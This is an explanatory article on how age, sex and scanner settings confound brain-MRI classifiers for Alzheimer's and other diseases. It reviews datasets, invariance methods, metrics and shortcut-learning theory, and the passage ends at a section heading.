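# Age and sex as confounders in brain-imaging classifiers, and methods that try to remove them

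## Brain scans, diagnostic classifiers and confounding

A brain-imaging classifier is a computer program that estimates from a brain scan whether a person has a particular disease, such as Alzheimer's. Researchers train a neural network on scans of patients and healthy people, known as controls, until its answers match the recorded diagnoses. Patients and controls usually differ in more than the disease. In dementia studies, for example, the patients tend to be older, and the proportion of women may differ. Age and sex both change how a brain looks on a scan, so a network can get many diagnoses right by detecting signs of age or sex. It will then misdiagnose young patients and healthy old people. Statisticians call variables like these, which are related to both the scan and the diagnosis, confounders.

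Age, sex, scanner and site are part of a scan's metadata, the information researchers record with it besides the diagnosis, and all of them can confound a study. Corrections range from matching patients and controls by age to training a network so that nobody can recover age from its internal representations. Researchers disagree about how much of the problem these corrections remove, and some argue that removing every trace of age can make diagnosis less accurate.

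### From scan to diagnosis

The usual input to a diagnostic classifier is a T1-weighted magnetic resonance image (MRI). An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to get a signal from hydrogen atoms, mostly those in water and fat. T1 measures how long the atoms take to recover after a pulse, and it differs between tissues. In a T1-weighted image, white matter, which contains the fibres connecting brain regions, is bright, grey matter is darker, and the fluid in and around the brain is nearly black. The image therefore shows anatomy well, including how thick the cortex is, how large the fluid-filled ventricles are, and how much a structure such as the hippocampus has shrunk. It does not show the amyloid and tau proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease, which require a different kind of scan. On a T1-weighted image, Alzheimer's is visible mainly as lost brain tissue, which people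 also lose as they age.

*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way of preparing a scan. Software strips the skull from the image, aligns the brain to a standard template, evens out the brightness and crops the result to a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 points, or nearly 885,000 brightness values. An encoder, the first part of the network, then reduces the cube to 64 numbers, called the representation. A smaller part of the network, the classifier proper, turns the representation into a probability for each diagnosis. Many systems instead use a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the scan, as the encoder, but they have the same two parts.

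Nobody chooses what the numbers in the representation stand for. Training adjusts the encoder and the classifier together, in small steps, to reduce the difference between the predicted probabilities and the recorded diagnoses. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. If a thinner cortex distinguishes patients from controls in the training scans, capturing thickness in the representation improves the network's predictions on those scans, whether disease or age caused the thinning.

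### Whom the datasets recruited

Four collections of scans recur in this research, and their participants differ considerably. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2004. Its organisers designed it to resemble a clinical trial population, according to ADNI's *Study Cohort Information*. They sort people on entry into cognitively unimpaired, mild cognitive impairment and dementia groups, using memory tests and the Clinical Dementia Rating, a scale on which 0 means no impairment. Screening excludes people whose dementia probably has a cause other than Alzheimer's, such as Parkinson's disease, so ADNI's patients are a more uniform group than a memory clinic would see. The current phase is to enrol about 1,500 people aged 55 to 90, according to UC San Diego's *Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative 4 (ADNI4)*.

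The Knight Alzheimer Disease Research Center in St. Louis compiled OASIS-3 retrospectively from several of its own projects over 30 years. The dataset has 2,842 MRI sessions from 1,378 people aged 42 to 95, of whom 755 were cognitively normal and 622 were at some stage of decline, according to Washington University in St. Louis's *Longitudinal Multimodal Neuroimaging, Clinical, and Cognitive Dataset for Normal Aging*. The centre's wider imaging collection illustrates the age and sex imbalance that can occur in data used for classifiers. In *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset*, Hoagey, McKay and colleagues (2025) found that people who joined with some impairment were 74.6 years old on average, against 68.4 for the unimpaired. Women made up 47% of the participants who showed impairment at any point and 59% of those who never did.

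Researchers use UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project, neither of which set out to recruit patients, largely as sources of healthy brain scans. UK Biobank enrolled about half a million volunteers from 2006 to 2010, most of them aged 40 to 70. Only around 5% of the people it invited took part, according to *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank*. It has since scanned 100,000 of the volunteers. The volunteers are healthier than the comparable population in the census. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* shows that 4.4% of them reported poor health, against 9.3% of the census population, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older.

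The Human Connectome Project's main release covers 1,206 healthy young adults, 1,113 of them with structural scans (*Current Data Releases*). They were aged 22 to 37, and many were twins because the project recruited mainly from Missouri families with twins (*Genetic and phylogenetic uncoupling of structure and function in human transmodal cortex*). A later branch of the project covers healthy adults from 36 to over 100. If a researcher took patients from ADNI's current phase and controls from the young-adult release, no patient would be under 55 and no control over 37, so a network could separate the two groups perfectly by age.

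### How age, disease and recruitment connect

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend drawing a causal graph of a dataset, with arrows from causes to their effects, before training anything on it. For a dementia classifier, one arrow runs from the disease to the scan, because the disease changes the tissue that the scanner records. The classifier infers the disease from the scan, which Castro and colleagues call an anticausal task because it infers a cause from its effect.

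Age affects both the brain scan and the risk of disease, because healthy brains change with age and older people are more likely to get the disease. *Causal Machine Learning for Healthcare and Precision Medicine* (2022) illustrates this with a causal graph of brain MRI, age and Alzheimer's disease. A network can therefore use signs of age in the scan to predict that someone is probably ill, without detecting any sign of the disease itself. Sex has the same place in the graph wherever men and women differ in their risk.

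The graph must also include recruitment, because both age and diagnosis can affect who gets into a study. Suppose that a disease is equally common at all ages, but a study's patients come from a geriatric ward and its controls are students. Age will then predict the disease very well in the dataset, even though it doesn't in the general population. Castro and colleagues note that this form of selection bias is hard to undo without knowing how participants were selected.

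A link between age and diagnosis gives the network a possible shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and fails when the data change. A network trained on confounded data does not always learn the shortcut, so researchers check for it by changing the test data. In a matched test set, patients and controls have the same distribution of ages, so age does not help predict the diagnosis. A reversed test set inverts the link, for instance by pairing young patients with old controls if the training patients were older. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates shortcut learning with such a reversal, in which a network that relies on the confounder makes errors.

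### Three situations under one name

The word "confounder" covers at least three situations, and they call for different treatment.

In some datasets, age and diagnosis are linked only because of who was recruited. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to recognise HIV infection from T1-weighted scans of 122 patients, aged 51 on average, and 223 controls, aged 45 on average. Ageing does not cause HIV infection, so the age gap is best explained by who joined the study. A hospital with a different mix of patients would not see the same age gap.

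In other cases, the disease really is more common in one group. Alzheimer's disease becomes more common with age in the clinic as well as in the dataset, so a doctor who ignored a patient's age would lose useful information. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives Alzheimer's and brain MRI as its example of a legitimate link that a classifier ought to use.

The disease may also look different in different groups. Using data from St. Louis, Hoagey and colleagues measured the thickness of the cortex in regions that Alzheimer's affects early. Thickness fell by 0.061 standard deviations per year of age among unimpaired people, but by only about 0.033 among people with a Clinical Dementia Rating of 1 (mild dementia). The two groups differed by 1.2 standard deviations at the average age, and their slopes imply a gap of about 1.5 for people ten years younger and 0.9 for people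 ten years older. Thinning of the cortex is thus a clearer sign of dementia in a younger person, and a network that applied one rule at every age would miss this difference. Hoagey and colleagues found no clear difference in slope at the other stages of impairment, so the pattern may not be general.

Real datasets mix these situations. The six-year age gap in St. Louis surely owes something to biology, but one of the two main studies behind the collection deliberately enrolled a younger group at risk of Alzheimer's, which widens the gap for reasons unrelated to the disease. Jones and colleagues add that the labels may also follow different rules in different groups. ADNI, for example, adjusts its memory-test cut-offs for education, so two people with the same score can receive different diagnoses.

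Where recruitment alone created the link between the confounder and the disease, Jones and colleagues consider it sound to rebalance the training data or remove the confounder from the representation. Where prevalence really differs between groups, they recommend ordinary training, and even giving the network the patient's age if it cannot infer age well from the scan. They also recommend ordinary training where biology makes the disease look different. If the difference in appearance is an accident of the data, for example because one region refers its patients for scans later in the illness, they know of no general remedy except better data. Researchers cannot tell from the scans and labels alone which situation holds, because two datasets with different histories can look identical. They have to choose a correction based on what they know about the disease and the recruitment. Jones, De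 Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing information which ordinary training would have used must lose some predictive information whenever the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

### Probes and invariance

To define "stripping" precisely, let X be the scan, Y the diagnosis, A the person's age or sex, and Z = g(X) the representation that the encoder g produces.

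A probe is a separate model that researchers train afterwards, with the encoder frozen, to predict A from Z. When Zhao and colleagues probed an ordinary network trained only to diagnose HIV, the predicted ages of the controls correlated at 0.95 with their real ages. A successful probe shows that Z contains the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* If the signs of disease are themselves correlated with age, a representation that contains only those signs will still predict age. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a stronger model might have found it. Parikh and colleagues therefore run several kinds of probe on each representation.

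Marginal invariance means that the representation has the same distribution at every age, or in both sexes:

p(z | a) = p(z) for every a, or in short Z ⊥ A.

The symbol ⊥ stands for statistical independence. If marginal invariance holds exactly, no probe can do better than guessing.

Class-conditional invariance asks for the same thing separately among patients and among controls:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every a and y, or in short Z ⊥ A | Y.

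The two come apart as soon as prevalence differs. Imagine a disease that affects 10% of people at 65 and 30% at 85, and a representation that records the signs of the disease and nothing else, with those signs the same at both ages. Old patients then look like younger patients, and old controls like younger controls, so class-conditional invariance holds. Marginal invariance fails, because the older group contains three times the share of patients. In symbols, with π<sub>a</sub> for the prevalence at age a,

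p(z | a) = π<sub>a</sub> p(z | Y = 1, a) + (1 − π<sub>a</sub>) p(z | Y = 0, a),

and the left side changes with π<sub>a</sub> even when the two distributions on the right do not change with age. To restore marginal invariance a method would have to disturb the signs of the disease.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that a classifier examines 100 patients and 400 controls, with these results:

| | Classifier's answer: diseased | Classifier's answer: healthy | Total |
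|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Controls | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients that the classifier correctly identifies, here 60%. Specificity is the share of controls that it correctly identifies, here 360 out of 400, or 90%. Accuracy is 420 out of 500, or 84%, but a program that always answered "healthy" would score 80% because most of the people are controls. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids rewarding a program for always choosing the larger group. It is 75% for the classifier in the table and 50% for the program.

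All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a scan "diseased". A lower threshold catches more patients but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect.

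None of these measures can distinguish a sign of disease from a sign of age. In the St. Louis data, the age gap between impaired and unimpaired people is 0.70 standard deviations. If ages in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, ranking people by age alone, without a scan, would give an AUROC of about 69%, but only 50% on an age-matched test set.

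## How age and sex show up in a brain scan

A network can use age or sex as a shortcut only if the scan reveals them. Age shows because a healthy brain loses tissue over the years and fluid fills the space. Sex shows mostly in head size, and also in small differences spread across the brain. Scanner settings can also indicate either one if, for example, the centre that scanned most of the older people used a different protocol from the others.

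### Ageing and Alzheimer's disease

*Brain structure changes over time in normal and mildly impaired aged persons* followed 78 people who were 70 to 78 at their first scan and remained cognitively normal. Over a median of 5.8 years, they lost about 2.6 ml of grey matter a year and gained about 3 ml of cerebrospinal fluid. The hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, shrank by 0.49% a year, faster than grey matter as a whole. *Characterization of Brain Volume Changes in Aging Individuals With Normal Cognition* followed 653 adults without dementia, using yearly scans for more than a decade. The frontal, parietal and temporal lobes lost the most cortex, though the rate of loss varied considerably from person to person.

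These yearly losses are small compared with the differences between people. Grødem, Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues (2026), in *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life*, analysed 18,520 scans from 8,311 healthy adults aged 18 to 97. Before 60, people's brain structures differ in volume almost entirely because they already differed in young adulthood. By 80, differences in the rate of change explain up to half of the variation. The ventricles are an exception, because their size reflects different rates of change from early adulthood onwards. They cite an estimate for healthy young adults in which four standard deviations of hippocampal volume equal 43% of the average, so one standard deviation is about 11%. At half a per cent a year, the hippocampus would take about twenty years to shrink by that much. Its volume alone is therefore a poor guide to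 age, and a network that estimates age well must be combining many weak cues.

Alzheimer's disease shrinks many of the structures that shrink with age. Loss of tissue in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, is a key feature of the disease but also occurs in typical ageing (Chauveau, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021, *Medial Temporal Lobe Subregional Atrophy in Aging and Alzheimer's Disease*). In *Lifespan Changes of the Human Brain In Alzheimer's Disease*, Coupé, Manjón and colleagues (2019) traced both processes over the whole lifespan by fitting two curves for each structure. They fitted one to 2,944 healthy people and the other to 1,385 patients aged 55 or over with Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment, plus the 1,877 healthy people under 55, who stood in for future patients.

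For total grey matter, the two curves separated at about 45 and met again at about 86. For the lateral ventricles, they separated at 42 and met at 93. The curves stayed distinguishable to the end of the age range only for the hippocampus and the neighbouring amygdala, and they never separated for two deep structures, the putamen and globus pallidus. The early separations deserve little weight because both curves are fitted to the same healthy people below 55, so any gap there comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The late overlap is based on data from real patients, although few of them were that old.

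Large ventricles are weaker evidence of disease at 90 than at 65. Hippocampal size remains informative, but only when compared with what is normal for the person's age. If the patients in a training set are older than the controls, both ageing and disease contribute to their smaller hippocampi.

Alzheimer's also affects the brain somewhat differently at different ages. *Patterns of progressive atrophy vary with age in Alzheimer's disease patients* compared repeated scans of 153 people with Alzheimer's, 339 with mild cognitive impairment and 191 controls. Younger Alzheimer's patients lost tissue faster in the parietal lobes, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and the upper temporal lobes. This fits the St. Louis finding that a thin cortex is a clearer sign of mild dementia in younger people.

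### Sex and head size

Men have larger heads and brains than women on average. *Sex differences in global metrics of brain size across the lifespan* (Vucic, Georges and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in 25,846 healthy people aged 5 to 89. The gap in cortical volume and surface area grew from about 0.4 standard deviations at age 5 to about 1.4 at 24, then stayed roughly level. If cortical volume is normally distributed with equal spread in both sexes, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations is enough to tell men from women with an AUROC of about 84% using volume alone.

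Head size alone is enough to classify most adults' sex correctly. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (Ebel, Domin and colleagues, 2023) used scans of 3,298 adults from north-eastern Germany, where the space inside the skull averaged 1,609 ml in men and 1,406 ml in women. Labelling everyone below 1,530 ml as female and everyone else as male was right 82.2% of the time.

Published classifiers do better than that, but head size may explain much of their success. Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?*, reviewed 35 studies of sex classification with more than 110,000 participants in all. Accuracy on T1-weighted scans ranged from 56% to 98%. Only a minority of the high-accuracy studies corrected for head size or tested their classifier on scans from elsewhere, and studies that ignored head size tended to report higher accuracy. The review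 suggests that many models detect physical scale rather than anything specific to male or female anatomy. However, it does not pool the results, and the studies also differ in age range, sample size and method, so it cannot show how much of the accuracy head size explains. It also gives two different dates for its literature search, two years apart.

Matching men and women by head size is a more direct test. Ebel and colleagues selected 1,166 people so that both sexes had practically the same distribution of head sizes. Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each point in the image one weight, still classified 92.7% of them correctly. It reached 92.2% on unmatched random samples of the same size, so matching did no harm beyond shrinking the training set. However, preparing the images had already removed much of the information about size. Without retraining, the classifier trained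 on the matched sample was right for 84.7% of people in the Human Connectome Project. No single region was indispensable, though the cerebellum alone gave an AUROC of 95%. *Representative scale-invariant characteristics of male and female brains in magnetic resonance images* (Toews, Vázquez Romaguera and colleagues, 2025) compared local image features after adjusting each for its size, and reached 91.9% accuracy.

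Several earlier studies had found much lower accuracy, between 59% and 70%, once they controlled for head size. One of them, *Effects of different intracranial volume correction methods on univariate sex differences*, saw it fall from above 80% to about 60%, according to Ebel and colleagues. These studies adjusted the measurements mathematically and did not match the participants, which seems to account for much of the disagreement. Wiersch, Hamdan and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate sex prediction of cisgender and transgender individuals without brain size bias*, tried both approaches on the same kind of data:

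| Training data | Accuracy, natural head sizes | Accuracy, matched head sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural head sizes | 96.9% | 79.2% |
| Natural head sizes, with the part predicted by head size subtracted | 61.8% | 73.0% |
| Men and women matched by head size | 86.7% | 92.6% |

The classifier in the top row relied on head size, because its accuracy fell by almost 18 points when head size no longer differed between the sexes. The bottom row shows that the scans contained enough other information to reach 92.6%. A classifier can therefore identify sex without using head size, but one trained on ordinary data is likely to rely on it. Dibaji, Ospel and colleagues (2024), in *Sex differences in brain MRI using deep learning toward fairer healthcare outcomes*, found the same tendency in a neural network trained on scans that kept their original size. The network classified 87% of people correctly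 overall but was biased at the extremes of brain size.

### Predicting age and sex in new cohorts

The most accurate results come from tests within a single cohort. *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI* (Juglan, Ligero and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of network on 34,918 UK Biobank participants from three imaging centres. It tested the networks on people from a fourth UK Biobank centre and three outside cohorts, all in the same age range of about 40 to 70. The table gives the results for the best of the three, a compact convolutional network called SFCN, and the age errors of a larger one, DenseNet.

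| Test data | People | AUROC for sex (SFCN) | Average age error (SFCN) | Average age error (DenseNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, fourth centre | 12,472 | 100% | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Dallas Lifespan Brain Study | 132 | 91% | 5.0 years | 7.3 years |
| Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative, healthy controls | 108 | 85% | 5.1 years | 6.2 years |
| IXI, a collection of healthy scans | 319 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.3 years |

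DenseNet's predicted ages had almost no correlation with the real ones, so its errors are a fair estimate of what guessing would give. SFCN's errors were 3.6 years smaller in UK Biobank but only 1 to 2.5 years smaller elsewhere. An error of five years is less impressive than it sounds because everyone in the test was between 40 and 70.

The fourth UK Biobank centre was an easy test because it used the same scanner model and protocol as the others. The outside scans were also prepared with partly different software, which may explain some of the drop in performance. Still, a near-perfect score inside UK Biobank did not predict performance outside it. A third network, the Swin Transformer, also had an AUROC of practically 100% for sex in UK Biobank, but 67% in the Dallas cohort.

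Networks can also recognise sex in the datasets that researchers use for Alzheimer's classifiers. Before training deliberately biased Alzheimer's classifiers, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained two networks to recognise sex, separately on ADNI, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project. They reported an F1 score for each sex, which combines the share of that sex that the network finds with the share of its answers for that sex that are right. A perfect score is 1. In ADNI and OASIS-3, the scores for men and women ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. In the Human Connectome Project, the two networks scored 0.91 and 0.94 for women.

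They also trained the networks to distinguish Black from White participants. Scores for White participants were 0.97 to 0.99, but answering "White" every time would score 0.94 on ADNI's test set of 132 White and 17 Black people. The scores for Black participants, 0.77 to 0.93 across the three datasets, are better evidence that the scans carry information about race. But these scores come from only 17, 39 and 33 people, so a few different predictions would change them noticeably.

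### Anatomy or scanner settings

Neither of these experiments can show whether the networks recognised people's anatomy or the way the scanner had recorded it. Operators choose settings such as the repetition time (the interval between successive radio pulses) and the echo time (the delay before the scanner reads the signal). Both affect contrast, which is how bright each tissue looks relative to the others. If two centres use different settings and one of them scans more women, contrast will predict sex regardless of any biological difference. In chest X-rays, acquisition settings contribute substantially to what networks can recognise about patients. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, asked whether the same is true of brain MRI.

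Two pretrained networks separated each scan into anatomy and contrast. MR-CLIP has one encoder for scans and another for the scanner settings stored with them. Training moves each scan's representation closer to that of its own settings and away from those of other scans' settings. The scan encoder outputs 512 numbers that mainly describe contrast. DIST-CLIP turns the scan into a new image that keeps the shapes of the brain but suppresses differences in brightness. It is trained to produce similar patches for the same anatomy under different protocols.

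The separation was far from complete in either direction when Avci and colleagues tested it with linear probes on 500 people from OASIS-3. Probes on the anatomy image explained 95% of the variation in head size, but they also identified which of 15 groups of scanners and protocols a scan came from with 42.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 6.7% for guessing. Probes on the contrast numbers identified the scanner group with 70.2% balanced accuracy, but they also explained 81% of the variation in head size.

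The separation of anatomy from contrast may be better than the head-size figure for contrast suggests. A probe given only the recorded scanner settings, and no image, explained 74% of the variation in head size. Avci and colleagues attribute this to links between settings and the kinds of people scanned with them. If they are right, most of the head-size information in the contrast numbers did not leak from the anatomy, and scanner settings can carry a good deal of information about the person scanned.

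The next step was to train new networks to predict age, sex and race from the raw scan, the anatomy image or the contrast numbers. The table shows balanced accuracy for sex and the average error in years for age. The last column is an estimate of the error if everyone were assigned the average age of their dataset. It is calculated from the published spread of ages, assuming a normal distribution.

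| Dataset | Sex: raw | Sex: anatomy | Sex: contrast | Age: raw | Age: anatomy | Age: contrast | Age: guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | 92% | 93% | 71% | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| ADNI | 94% | 93% | 74% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Human Connectome Project | 95% | 96% | 81% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| All three together | 96% | 96% | 78% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

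Classifiers predicted sex as accurately from the anatomy image as from the raw scan in every case. They were clearly less accurate using contrast, but still better than guessing. Much of the anatomical signal for sex could be head size, since Avci and colleagues kept the scans at their original size and did not match men and women on head size. For race, accuracy from anatomy was between 81% and 90% in the separate datasets. Accuracy from contrast was about 70% in two of them and 50%, no better than guessing, in ADNI, which had only 84 Black participants.

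The age results make sense only alongside the last column. The Human Connectome Project has the lowest error, 2.7 years, but its participants are so close in age that guessing does equally well. In ADNI, contrast barely improved on guessing. For the three datasets together, the error from contrast was 5.2 years, close to what a network would achieve by identifying each scan's dataset and answering with that dataset's average age. OASIS-3 was the only dataset in which contrast revealed appreciably more about age than guessing the average would.

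A signal that comes from anatomy should survive a change of scanner better than one that comes from settings. For sex, it mostly did:

| Trained on | Tested on | Raw | Anatomy | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 88% | 89% | 59% |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 76% | 84% | 70% |
| OASIS-3 | Human Connectome Project | 65% | 82% | 50% |
| ADNI | Human Connectome Project | 62% | 81% | 51% |
| Human Connectome Project | OASIS-3 | 72% | 71% | 53% |
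| Human Connectome Project | ADNI | 60% | 61% | 50% |

Contrast was nearly useless in five of the six transfers. The anatomy image helped most when the networks were trained on older people and tested on the young adults of the Human Connectome Project. It made no difference in the opposite direction, perhaps because the sex differences seen at 29 are harder to recognise in brains 45 years older.

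For age, the transfers between OASIS-3 and ADNI are informative. Networks trained on raw scans from either dataset were off by about 5.2 years on the other, and those trained on anatomy images by about 5.5. Transfers involving the Human Connectome Project gave errors of 26 to 51 years, but it is unclear how much of this came from the change of scanner, because the networks were also tested on ages absent from their training data. The project's participants average 29 years and ADNI's average 75, so a network trained on the project that predicted 29 for everyone in ADNI would be off by about 46 years. The network trained on raw scans was off by 42. In the other direction, ADNI has nobody under 55, so a network that never predicted an age below 55 would be off by at least about 26 years on average, and the actual error was 30.

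Differences between the networks also limit all of the comparisons. Avci and colleagues used a large network for the images and a much smaller one for the contrast numbers, so part of the gap may reflect the networks and not the information available to them. On FLAIR scans, a type of MRI that darkens the fluid, balanced accuracy for sex was 83% from anatomy, 75% from contrast and only 71% from the raw scan. The anatomy and contrast data were both derived from the raw scan, so its low figure must reflect how well that network learned. On T1-weighted scans, where training went better, the advantage of anatomy is large and consistent enough to be convincing.

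Harmonisation adjusts scans from different machines so that they look as if they came from the same one, which limits how much age and sex information it can remove. Even if it worked perfectly, it would remove the contrast signal but leave the anatomy, from which a network could still recognise sex in ADNI with about 93% balanced accuracy instead of 94%. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, tested harmonisation with DIST-CLIP on people who had each been scanned on several machines. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the site fell from 79% to 42%, but the average error of age predictions hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.9 years.

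Harmonisation is still worthwhile where scanner settings differ between patients and controls. But to hide age, a method would have to change the apparent size of the ventricles, hippocampus and cortex, and diagnosing Alzheimer's from a T1-weighted scan depends on those same structures.

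## How a classifier learns to diagnose from age or sex

If patients and controls differ enough in age, a network can match the recorded diagnoses most accurately by estimating each person's age and ignoring the disease. Bayes' rule shows when this happens.

### When age is the better cue

Let M be a marker, meaning a true sign of the disease on the scan, and let A record whether the person is over 70. If M and A are independent among patients and also among controls, the odds of disease are a product of three factors:

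P(Y = 1 | M, A) / P(Y = 0 | M, A) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [P(M | Y = 1) / P(M | Y = 0)] × [P(A | Y = 1) / P(A | Y = 0)]

The factors are the odds before anyone looks at the scan, the evidence from the marker and the evidence from age.

Suppose a training set has 100 patients and 100 controls, so the prior odds of disease are 1. Eighty of the patients and 20 of the controls are over 70. The marker is present in 70% of patients and 30% of controls. Being over 70 multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and being younger multiplies them by 1/4. The marker multiplies them by 7/3 if present and by 3/7 if absent.

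| Age | Marker | Patients | Controls | Odds of disease | Most accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70 | Present | 56 | 6 | 9.3 | Diseased |
| Over 70 | Absent | 24 | 14 | 1.7 | Diseased |
| 70 or under | Present | 14 | 24 | 0.58 | Healthy |
| 70 or under | Absent | 6 | 56 | 0.11 | Healthy |

The best answer follows age in every row because the marker is never strong enough to outweigh it. Using age alone gives the right diagnosis for 160 of the 200 people, and using the marker alone gives it for 140. The 40 people misdiagnosed by age are all of the older controls and all of the younger patients. The next table shows what happens when the ages in the test data change. Its last column gives the AUROC for ranking people by the odds in the table above.

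| Test data | Patients over 70 | Controls over 70 | Accuracy, age alone | Accuracy, marker alone | AUROC of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80% | 20% | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| Matched | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| Reversed | 20% | 80% | 20% | 70% | 26% |

On the matched test set, accuracy is no better than guessing, but the AUROC is 60%. The predicted odds still depend on the marker, which helps rank people of the same age even though it never changes a diagnosis. Reporting only AUROC can therefore make a network look less dependent on age than reporting accuracy would.

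Most real signs of disease vary by degree, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the marker is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and a cut-off halfway between the two averages is right 70% of the time, as before. The best classifier lowers the cut-off by 1.3 standard deviations for people over 70 and raises it by as much for everyone else. It detects 97% of the older patients but only 21% of the younger ones, and it labels 79% of healthy older people as diseased. Its accuracy is 82% on data like the training set, 59% on the matched set and 36% on the reversed one.

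Training pushes a network towards these odds because cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. Collecting more scans in the same way would only make the network's estimate of these odds more precise.

The assumption that age and the marker are independent fails for markers such as hippocampal volume, which ageing also reduces. The marker's factor then becomes P(M | Y = 1, A) / P(M | Y = 0, A), which compares how likely the marker value is in patients and in controls of that age. Age now affects the odds both as evidence of disease and by setting which marker values are normal. Recruiting older patients or younger controls changes only the factor for age as evidence. That factor times the prior odds gives the odds of disease at each age in the training set, and using those odds is a shortcut only if they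 differ in the clinic.

### Cues that are easy to learn

The odds describe an ideal classifier that reads every cue equally well. A real network may use age even when the disease marker predicts the diagnosis better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They trained small networks on artificial data with two correlated cues. One cue indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other was larger in the input but usually less reliable, and never more.

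Because the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would make some use of the less reliable one, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more each network relied on it than the ideal classifier would. Linear networks hardly differed from the ideal, but networks with nonlinear units overused the larger cue, and deeper networks did so more. ResNet-18, a common image network, also relied too much on the larger shape when trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, even when the smaller shape was the better predictor.

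The finding suggests that age and sex have an advantage in brain scans, although the study did not test any. Head size affects the whole image and the ventricles are large dark cavities, whereas each hippocampus takes up only a few millilitres.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that an easy cue can also stop a network from learning the real rule. In the paper's model, the correct label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input agrees with the label in nearly all the training examples. A small network trained in the usual way learns the third input first, at an exponential rate, which suppresses its learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the label and 0% where it does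 not. Without the cue, about the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the rule.

The proof applies only when exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of exceptions constant, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule too, without forgetting the cue. The theorem therefore fits a study with almost no young patients better than it fits the 80/20 example.

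A simpler model shows how the strength of a cue trades off against the imbalance in the data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), each input contains a true cue of strength β<sub>c</sub>, which always matches the label, and a spurious cue of strength β<sub>s</sub>, which matches it in a share α of cases. When training starts, the network's weight on the spurious cue grows faster if

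β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>.

A spurious cue that matches the label in 80% of cases can gain this lead over the true cue, which is never wrong, but only if it is more than 1.7 times as strong.

More data can help if the true signs of disease predict the diagnosis better than age or sex does but are harder to learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression, in which a complicated rule needs a longer description than a simple one. Networks switch from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once there is enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the longer description. A brain-imaging study with a few hundred patients may well have too little data for that switch. In the 80/20 example, no amount of data would be enough, because age is both easier to learn and the better predictor.

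Researchers do not fully agree on whether networks must behave this way. Hermann and colleagues conclude from a mathematical analysis that the bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes an experiment with images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, either of which was enough to identify the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, which is simpler. Changing the activation function, the nonlinear operation inside each unit, could make the network rely more on either half, but did not eliminate shortcut learning.

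In experiments on medical and other real images, *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) found that spurious cues did harm only when they were easier to learn than the true ones. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) found that ethnicity was an easier shortcut than age in face photographs when both were equally linked to the label. In brain scans, sex is probably an easier cue than age, since networks recognise it much more reliably.

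### Alzheimer's classifiers trained on biased data

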